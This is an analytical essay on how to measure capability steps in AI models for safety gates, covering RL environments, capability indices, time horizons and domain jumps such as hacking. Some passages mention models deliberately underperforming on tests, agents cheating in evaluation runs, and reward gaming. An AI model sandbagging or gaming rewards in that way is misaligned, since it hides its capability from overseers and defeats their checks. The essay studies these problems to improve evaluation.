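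These experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion weights, and the largest budget was about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around a millionth of the compute in a frontier training run. The gap grew with compute, but nobody knows whether it keeps growing up to frontier scale. Testing on unfamiliar repositories also favours models trained on many repositories, an advantage that might matter less to a company that works in one. He and colleagues claim only the order of the exponents, which held in all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain they tested.

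The quality of training environments can also matter when compute is equal. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) is a small study of 500 artificial web environments, in which language models checked the environments and repaired faults before training. It reports that models trained in the checked environments did better on established web tests than models trained in the raw ones. Each run took about three hours on one chip.

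Developers' own reports provide weaker evidence about what caused an improvement. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that RL on artificial agent tasks alone substantially improved scores on three other sets of agent tasks. The baseline was the same model before that RL, so compute and environments both changed. The MiMo team also increased compute and the variety of environments together. Its model improved at mathematics and general reasoning as well as coding, but the result doesn't show how much each input contributed.

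### Why environments are hard to count

Anthropic's thousands of RL environments might be separate applications or many variants of a few dozen. The software experiments by He and colleagues used 128 environments from only 11 repositories.

Even the effort that goes into one environment varies. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports using about 223,000 model tokens to generate each environment. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared several generation methods that used only 23,000 to 29,000 tokens for each environment kept, including tokens spent on rejected environments, which were about half of those built.

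Difficulty depends on the model being trained. In the most common methods, an attempt teaches the model something only if it scores better or worse than other attempts at the same task. If the model succeeds with probability *p* and makes 16 attempts, the chance of a mixture of successes and failures is

1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶.

This is 87 percent when *p* is 12 percent, but only 15 percent when *p* is 1 or 99 percent. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by permanently dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time. A model's successor may therefore learn little from a collection that was useful for the original model, even though the number of environments is unchanged. A collection may also become useful when a model first begins to solve tasks it used to fail every time. DeepSeek tried 50 of its artificial tasks on several models. The model used to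 create them solved 12 percent, while the best outside model solved 62 percent.

The grader determines what the model learns from a task. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. Several agents attempt each new task, and another then looks for factual errors, mismatches between the task and its grading, and ways to earn the reward without doing the work.

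Thomson trained models with a grader that rewarded claims backed by the sources they cited. In the smaller model's first RL stage, the share of claims with no citation fell from 13 to about 1 percent, and the model had learned to add citations by the halfway point. Citations to irrelevant sources fell only from 19 to 14 percent, because finding the right source is harder than adding any source. He and colleagues also found that scoring intermediate steps made each attempt worth 1.4 to 2.1 ordinary ones, an improvement that a count of environments would also miss.

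Models can now generate environments in bulk, but these artificial environments are worth less than real ones. In tests by He and colleagues with equal numbers of each, an artificial environment from the best method was worth 0.71 of a real one. Artificial tasks were worth about half as much as real tasks, and artificial attempts about a third as much as real attempts. Adding too many artificial examples made the model worse than training on the real ones alone, which happened at about nine artificial examples per real one for environments but only 1.4 for attempts. He and colleagues suggest that environments hold up better because they are working programs, so the computer that runs them rejects impossible behaviour.

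### Units for measuring environments

A useful unit should increase when, and only when, practice material improves a model. The comparison between one repository and eight showed that the raw number of environments does not meet this requirement.

Distinct tasks are easier to define. He and colleagues discarded tasks whose descriptions were too similar and got almost the same exponent with five other rules for judging similarity. But a developer can double the number of distinct tasks and gain almost nothing if the tasks all take place in a few worlds.

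The number of worlds, or domains covered, predicted improvement best, and a developer could report it without revealing the tasks. The count can mislead, because two repositories may be nearly identical and a single large one may contain many kinds of work. It also does not reflect graders or difficulty, so a developer should also report the share of tasks on which the new model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

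Expert hours look unpromising as a unit because environments can be generated with little or no expert time, though none of these experiments tested the unit. Hours might reflect quality when lawyers and programmers have to design realistic tasks and check the grading. But He and colleagues priced a generated environment at about $4, and a company that replaced its experts with a good generator could report fewer hours and lower spending while its supply of environments grew.

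Some people would not look for a unit because they think environments matter only through the compute spent on them. Some evidence supports this view. In one experiment, training on thousands of attempts at a single problem produced nearly the same reasoning performance as training on a full collection, which suggests that some RL brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. The gain that He et al. found from dividing the budget better was also smaller than the gain from doubling compute. And if models write the environments, one could add the compute they use to the total.

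The fixed-compute experiments rule out the strong version of this view, because equal compute gave clearly unequal results. Including the compute used to generate the environments wouldn't help the view much. A model with 30 billion active weights uses about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so generating 10,000 environments at 223,000 tokens each would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the RL compute used to train Thomson.

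A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, in which compute and environments each limit the gain from the other. When total compute rose tenfold, He and colleagues' best allocation used 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks and a model 1.8 times as large. A developer with far fewer environments than its compute could use might therefore get a large step in capability just by acquiring more, with no advance sign in its FLOP count.

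That developer could measure the step directly by training two copies of one model with the same RL compute, one in the old environments and one in the new, and testing both in environments that neither collection contains. A small-scale trial would take little compute and could come before the full run. Since the advantage of varied environments grew with compute in He and colleagues' experiments, the developer should treat the result as a lower bound and repeat the trial at two or three compute budgets to see how fast the difference grows.

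## Capability indices and time horizons as measures of step size

Testing two copies of a model in the same unfamiliar environments shows which copy is better in those environments, but a gate needs a score that can compare any two systems, whatever their developers changed. A single benchmark can't provide one for long, because it separates models only in its middle range, which models now cross quickly. As Ho and colleagues explain in their paper on combining benchmarks, two weak models can both score 0 percent, and two strong ones 100 percent, even when one is much better than the other. One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into an index, and another is to order tasks by how long they take people.

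### The Epoch Capabilities Index and AECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the benchmark's slope sets how fast scores rise with ability around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce a table of results with many gaps.

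The arithmetic is easier with log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), because the formula then becomes log-odds = *α*(*C* − *D*). Suppose two models have taken two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% (log-odds 0) | 12% (log-odds −2) |
| Model B | 73% (log-odds 1) | 50% (log-odds 0) |

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so let A's ability be 0 and the easy benchmark's slope be 1. Given the scores on the easy benchmark, its difficulty is then 0 and B's ability is 1. B scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 1. A's ability is one unit below that difficulty, and its log-odds on the hard benchmark are −2, so the hard benchmark's slope is 2.

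A third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88 percent. The log-odds of that score are 2, which puts the model's ability one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, at 2. Its predicted score on the easy benchmark is also 88 percent. This is how the index compares models that have few benchmarks in common.

Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and the third model were those two, each unit would be worth 10 points and B would score 140. Real results never fit this exactly, and Epoch AI scores only models with at least four benchmark results. It also refits all the scores when new results arrive, which can change old scores slightly. A company that sets a gate in points would therefore have to specify which version of the index it uses.

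In Epoch AI's table from September 2026, the 90 percent intervals for leading models are about six points wide. Two months later, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) announced a method that gives better-justified intervals and compares models directly. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GPT-6 Astra has a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A gate could use such probabilities, for example by requiring testing whenever there is more than a 10 percent chance that a new model is five points above the last one tested.

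Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that perfect scores are still a problem. The log-odds of 100 percent are infinite, so the analyst has to replace the score with a slightly lower one. In the example above, a model tested only on the hard benchmark, with a perfect score, would get 163 points if 100 percent became 99 percent, and about 175 if it became 99.9 percent. Using more benchmarks reduces the effect, but it is largest for the strongest models, whose steps matter most.

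Anthropic's version, AECI, uses the same method and adds the company's internal benchmarks. These may cover skills that public tests miss, but outsiders can't refit the index without them. Anthropic first published AECI scores only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to estimate the values from it. The analysis also describes an early mistake, in which Anthropic set the later of its two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 instead of the earlier one. The two are 4.3 points apart on Epoch AI's scale. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake stretched every step by 27 percent until Anthropic corrected it.

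### METR's time horizon

METR's measure uses nearly the same equation, but a task's difficulty comes from people instead of from the models' own scores. If *p* is an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*),

where *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to the agent's results. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are 0, or 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. With *a* at 4.2 and *b* at 0.7, that is 64 minutes. The 80 percent horizon, where the log-odds are 1.39, is 16 minutes.

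METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where the human times come from. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. The professionals have about five years' experience but no prior knowledge of the project, so an employee who already knew it would probably be faster. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that people typically attempt each task about four times. For 29 percent of tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used a value provided by an expert.

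To test an AI agent, METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and check that it had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and GPT-5's about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on every two-hour task. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

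Such figures depend heavily on how long people are estimated to take on each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts on which people failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time of the frontier horizon changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, so the ratio between two models stays the same. Step size is a ratio, so it is less sensitive to such errors than the horizons themselves. An error that grows with task length would still change the ratio. For instance, METR may have hired more skilled people for its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short, but ErnestScribbler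 could not test for this.

The ratio between two successive models' horizons is still noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released 15 months later and was plainly better. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) narrowed the intervals by expanding the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Most of the changes in models' horizons came from the new tasks and from chance, so a step is only meaningful if both models were tested on the same suite.

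### Why recent models are harder to measure

METR published the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that the tasks in the older suite are too short. The analysis of AECI scores predicted a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but the longest task in that suite takes a person 30 hours, so no result on it could have confirmed the prediction.

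Longer tasks take far more human work to prepare. Four human attempts at a 30-hour task take 120 hours of skilled work, and four attempts at a month-long task would take about 640. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that the cost of this work will keep rising with capability. A tester who can't afford human attempts has to guess the times, which makes the horizon harder to interpret because it is less closely tied to how long people actually take.

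The other difficulty is measuring judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL works best where a program can check the answer, so a horizon fitted only to checkable tasks may show a large step even if a model has hardly improved at choosing research directions. Kinniment and colleagues also use a newer index, MCI, and document its statistical model in an appendix next to the time horizon diagnostics.

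Results from real work also suggest caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted ECI scores into 80 percent time horizons and compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect step size, but Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. The comparison tests the conversion as much as the time horizon, because METR had not measured these horizons. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

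### The pace of progress

Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, the time horizon would double about every four months if the score rose by 14 points a year, and about every ten months if it rose by 6.

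ECI points can also be converted into the compute multiples that companies used in their old gates. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are 21 points apart on the ECI and 0.88 apart on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone*, where a fourfold increase in pretraining compute corresponded to about 0.23. A fourfold increase therefore corresponds to roughly 5.6 ECI points, or between 4 and 7 depending on which family of Llama models is used for the conversion. A gain of 14 points a year would cross a fourfold gate two or three times a year, regardless of which axes the gain came from.

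Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places the start of the faster trend in April 2024. Progress accelerated on three of the four metrics it examined, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, WeirdML, a test taken without tools, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check.

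Part of the acceleration may come from the tests. Many benchmarks published since 2024 require mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them to an index shifts what it measures as "general ability" towards those skills. The mix of tasks in METR's suite also changes with length, because its short and longer tasks come from different collections. The ECI and the time horizon both show faster progress from 2024, but they are not fully independent evidence of it.

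Growth may have sped up again more recently. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. The frontier stood at 162 in June and would have reached only about 168 by November if it had kept rising by 14 points a year. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but stress that it is one data point.

METR estimated that progress on AECI inside Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's interval for the overall speed-up as about 1.3- to 3-fold. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic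 in October 2026* (2026).

The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. An interval from 1.3 to 3 is compatible with either view. If a threshold lies well inside the measurement's margin of error, the policy has to specify how to resolve uncertain cases, and a safety rule shouldn't resolve them in the developer's favor.

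### Whether equal numbers of points are equal steps

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The main objection is that the equal spacing comes from the formula, not the test results. In the earlier example, the three models had abilities of 0, 1 and 2, so the two steps between them were equal. Replacing each ability *C* with e^*C* changes these values to 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which makes the second step almost three times as large as the first. Every predicted score stays the same if the formula then takes the logarithm of ability before comparing it with difficulty. Benchmark results therefore support the order of the models but can't show which scale is right, so the relative size of the gaps depends on the statistician's choice of scale.

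METR's equation uses the logarithm of task length, but a time horizon can be reported as either the logarithm or the length itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, this step of 426 was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, it was five points, a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The comparison in minutes seems implausible as a measure of general capability, but it might be right for someone who cares only about the length of a job that an agent can do.

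Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps in the time horizon are not equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A gate at every doubling would have triggered several times in the flat region for a small gain in ability.

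Epoch AI notes that its capabilities index (ECI) can be linear while other things people care about are not. For each benchmark, it publishes a curve that converts an ECI score into an expected result. A developer can use these curves to estimate how a five-point step would change the expected result on a particular test of hacking or biology, which is more useful than knowing only the number of points.

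A gate mainly has to detect when a new step is larger than recent ones that developers took safely and learned from, which doesn't require a universal unit of capability. Models released close together share many benchmarks on which neither scores near 0 or 100 percent, so comparing their steps depends less on the formula. Keeping the same five-point threshold for decades would be much harder to defend.

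### Input and output measures compared

| | Input measure, such as FLOP | Output measure, such as ECI or time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows it | Roughly, before training | After training and testing |
| What an auditor needs | Records of chips and running time | Access to the model and to good tests |
| Gains it catches | Those from the inputs it counts | Those from any axis, if the tests bring them out |
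| Main causes of an underestimate | Progress on an axis it doesn't count | Saturated tests, weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance |
| Easiest way to evade it | Move spending to an uncounted axis | Test with a poor scaffold or a small budget |

METR's testing takes one to two weeks, which is a short delay because the frontier, at 14 points a year, rises only about half a point in two weeks. During that time, though, someone could steal the model, or the developer could use it to help build its successor. Independent scores may come even later or never. In mid-2026, METR had no time horizon for several prominent models, including GPT-5.5, citing limited capacity.

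An output measure captures only the abilities its tests cover. The ECI shows the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which pretraining loss would probably not have shown, but Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its own domain.

Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) do so more aggressively. This inflates the score, which at worst triggers a gate too early. Weak elicitation lowers the score, so a company that wants to avoid a gate has a reason to elicit badly. But companies also want high scores for advertising, so a regulator could require a company to use its best published result on any test as its result for the gate.

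Even with careful measurement, the result depends on which output is measured. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours.

| Measure of the step from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 | Size |
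|---|---|
| ECI | 7.5 points |
| Equivalent increase in pretraining compute, at 5.6 points per fourfold | About 6× |
| Time horizon, at five points per doubling | About 2.8× |
| Speed of people using the model, on one task | 1.8× |

None of the figures is precise, because the middle two rows are conversions and the last comes from a small pilot, but a gate at a fourfold increase would trigger on the second row and not on the third or fourth. The speed of people using the model is the closest measure to a real-world effect, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

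Deliberate underperformance is the hardest problem for output measures, because a score reflects a model's full capability only if the model is trying. Comparing scores with training inputs provides a partial check. If a developer has spent much more on training and RL and the new model scores no better than the old one, either the training failed or the test missed the improvement, and the developer should find out which before continuing. This check detects only large shortfalls. If a model underperformed by two or three ECI points, equivalent to a time horizon about a third shorter than its true one, its score would still be within the ordinary margin of error.

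## Large jumps in one domain inside a small average step

An accurate score on a general index can still hide a large step if most of the gain falls in one domain. Suppose a developer tests two successive models in ten domains, among them writing, mathematics and hacking. Nine domains gain 1 point each and hacking gains 30. The average gain is

(9 × 1 + 30) / 10 = 3.9 points,

the same as if every domain had gained 3.9. A gate at an average of five points would not trigger. With the other nine domains at 1 point, hacking could gain 41 points before the average reached five.

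More generally, if a domain makes up a share *w* of the index and gains *d* points while the rest gain *m*, the index rises by

*w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *m*.

An index that leaves the domain out altogether has a *w* of zero, and would show a gain of 1 point in this example.

### Residuals from a fitted score

The ECI fits one ability to each model instead of averaging its scores, but that ability is still a compromise between domains. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on each of ten equally difficult benchmarks, and each point of ability raises the log-odds of a score by 0.1. The new model performs one point better on nine of them, scoring 52.5 percent, and 30 points better on the tenth, a hacking benchmark, scoring 95.3 percent. Under the squared-error rule Epoch AI used for its original index, the single ability that best fits these results is only 2.7 points above the old model's,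 and it predicts a score of 56.8 percent on every benchmark.

In this case the fit hides the jump more than a plain average of the ten gains does, because the benchmark has a ceiling. The first 15 points of extra hacking ability raise the score from 50 to 82 percent, and the next 15 raise it only to 95.

The jump is visible in the residuals, which are the actual scores minus the predicted ones. They are −4.3 percentage points on each of the nine ordinary benchmarks and +38.5 on the hacking benchmark. Real models also have sizeable residuals. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a thinking budget and Grok 3 had the same ECI score, 138.1, but Claude solved 36 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems and Grok solved 56 percent.

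Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* turns such residuals into index points. The method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates the model's ability from one domain's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. To measure a step, one can compare the gap between the two scores in the old and new models. The method can detect a sudden jump by one model, but it can't show that a whole domain is advancing faster than the rest, because Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the pace of the general index.

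Calculating a domain's residuals requires benchmarks in that domain. The general index contains almost no hacking tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 before it could calculate a hacking score.

### How much one general factor explains

If all abilities rose together, a small average step could not contain a large jump in one domain. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts two extreme models, one in which every benchmark measures its own unrelated skill and one in which a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks share.

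Most evidence suggests that AI capability is close to a single general ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component explained 79.4 percent of the variance in frontier models' scores, and that no second factor exceeded what random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75 percent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90 percent for the first component and 7 percent for the second, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test.

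The choice of benchmarks affects these figures. The study of 156 models presents its result partly as a criticism of current testing, since many popular benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. An older analysis of 29 models, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found three moderately correlated factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

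Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same domain and 0.68 for pairs in different domains. It warned that benchmarks covering several years of models will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Burnham analysed a second dimension of capability for Epoch AI in 2025. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, two components explained most of the variance. The first was roughly general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because Claude models tended to combine strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch AI's domain scores later developed the same idea, using domains chosen in advance instead of components derived from the data.

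Steps can be uneven across domains even when a general factor explains 79 percent of the variance in benchmark scores. The remaining 21 percent has a standard deviation about half as large as the general part's (√(20.6/79.4) ≈ 0.51). If general ability varies across the sample with a standard deviation of 10 points, the residual on a typical benchmark has a standard deviation of about 5. This hardly affects a comparison between a model from 2023 and one from 2026. But if two successive models were 4 points apart in general ability and their residuals were unrelated, the difference between those residuals would have a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points, which is larger than the general gain. The true figure is probably lower, because successive models from one developer usually share strengths and some of the residual is measurement error. Still, high correlations across years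 of models can't establish that the next step will be even.

A factor analysis probably wouldn't reveal a new jump either. It identifies skills that vary together across many models, and one model that suddenly excels at one thing adds little to the total variance. It would be better to look for the jump in that model's residuals.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking is the best-documented case. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it described a leap in finding software flaws and in exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each.

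To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a hacking score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Newer, harder benchmarks separated the two models. Some commentators had seen no difference between them, partly because they used results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were close to the maximum on the older tests.

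The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million of free use, so much of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model was probably better mainly at judging their severity and avoiding false alarms overall. Those improvements may still matter, since people have to check whatever a model reports.

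The general index shows no comparable jump. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and at 14 points a year the frontier should have reached about 162 by June 2026, which it did. Seven months at that pace equals about 8 points, so the model's exploitation score was roughly 8 points above trend while the general frontier was on trend. This comparison is indirect because it uses the general frontier rather than a general score for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had no general score for the early version. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz similarly judged that the model as a whole did not break the trend once he allowed for its size and the time since earlier models. However, he thought the renewed ability to build larger models was itself effectively a break, and that hacking ability had crossed a frightening threshold.

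### The hardest simulated network

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI had built. AISI then built harder networks, and on 1 December 2026 its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on the hardest, a well-secured network whose designers had deliberately left no way in.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to compromise a test network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive wrote of the network, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

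The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with either model, or how well the models would do against an alert security team. The difference between the models is more informative than the level they reached, at least if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access. Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave some uncertainty, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all twelve about one time in 20.

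A jump from no successes to success on every attempt doesn't show how large the underlying gain is. Errors compound over the many stages of an attack, so a moderate improvement in reliability can change the result completely. Tests with several levels of difficulty give a better idea of the gain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete simulated attacks.

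| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 49 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 |
| AISI's hardest network, completed runs | 0% | 100% | 100 |

The step was large on almost every test, but its size varied widely. An equal average of the four FrontierCyber levels would give a gain of 21.5 points and hide that gains on individual levels ranged from 0 to 49 points. A single hacking score therefore has the same weakness as a general index, and at least exploitation and discovery need separate scores.

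This case is a less clear example of a hidden jump than Mythos Preview, because the best general ECI score also rose by 12 points between June and November. A gate on the general index might therefore have triggered anyway, but it would not have shown that the next model could take over a network its predecessor had never taken over. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told all organisations to reconsider their risks.

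### Uneven ability at AI research

AI agents' success at research tasks is just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate from 1 August to 18 October was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

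OpenAI also reported overall success rates by task length. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that these increases don't isolate a change in capability, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If staff had handed over more monitoring and less serving code, the average would have risen with no improvement in the agents. A large gain in one domain can also raise the average only slightly. If serving code made up a tenth of the tasks and a new model raised success on it from 25 to 79 percent, the overall rate would rise by only 5.4 points.

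In research, a gain in the weakest skill may matter most because it removes a bottleneck, whereas in hacking the danger comes from the strongest skill. Suppose a research project has five stages of equal length, and agents do four of them ten times as fast as people, while people still do the fifth. The project takes (4 × 0.1 + 1) / 5, or 28 percent, of its original time, a 3.6-fold speed-up. If the next model can also do the fifth stage ten times as fast, the speed-up becomes tenfold. Shah and colleagues tolerate sudden gains in one narrow ability because other abilities will probably limit the system, but that reasoning fails when the narrow ability was itself the limit.

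### Alarms for a single domain

The simplest fix is to publish the largest domain gain next to the average. In the opening example, the developer would report 30 points next to 3.9, and nobody would have to decide beforehand which domain was dangerous. But the largest gain depends on how the developer divides capabilities into domains. If it merged hacking with a programming domain that gained 1 point, the largest gain would fall to 15.5. A developer should therefore settle its list of domains before testing the new model. The largest gain may also be in a harmless domain, such as chess.

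Separate limits avoid that problem by covering only domains in which a jump would be dangerous. Company policies already set separate thresholds, but these apply to a model's level of capability rather than to the size of an increase. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, for example, covers a model that can carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A step limit would require a fresh assessment whenever the hacking score rose by, say, eight points, even if the model was below the Critical threshold.

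Such limits need tests that are neither too easy nor too hard, and these are scarce. Epoch AI calculates a domain score only if a model scores between 5 and 95 percent on at least two of the domain's benchmarks. In June 2026, the best models were close to the top score on every public benchmark it knew of for finding flaws in source code. AISI's hardest network went from impossible to solved in one step, so AISI can use it to measure the next step only by time and cost.

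A third option keeps a single number but gives dangerous domains more weight. If hacking counts for half of the index and the other nine domains share the rest equally, the index in the example rises by 15.5 points instead of 3.9. However, this weighting makes a jump harder to see in a domain that wasn't expected to be dangerous. If the 30-point gain were in one of the nine lightly weighted domains, the index would rise by only 2.6 points, which is less than the unweighted average.

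Separate limits seem best for dangers that people have already identified. For other capabilities, the largest gain in any single domain is a useful warning, as long as someone then investigates whether that domain matters.

### Large gains that appear by chance

With many domains, some large gain will appear by chance. The intervals for leading models' general ECI scores are about six points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2.6 points for the difference between two models. A single domain has fewer benchmarks, so its standard error should be larger, say 4 points. An alarm set two standard errors (8 points) above the typical gain would then go off falsely 2.3 percent of the time in one domain. The chance of at least one false alarm is 21 percent with ten independent domains (1 − 0.977¹⁰) and 60 percent with 40.

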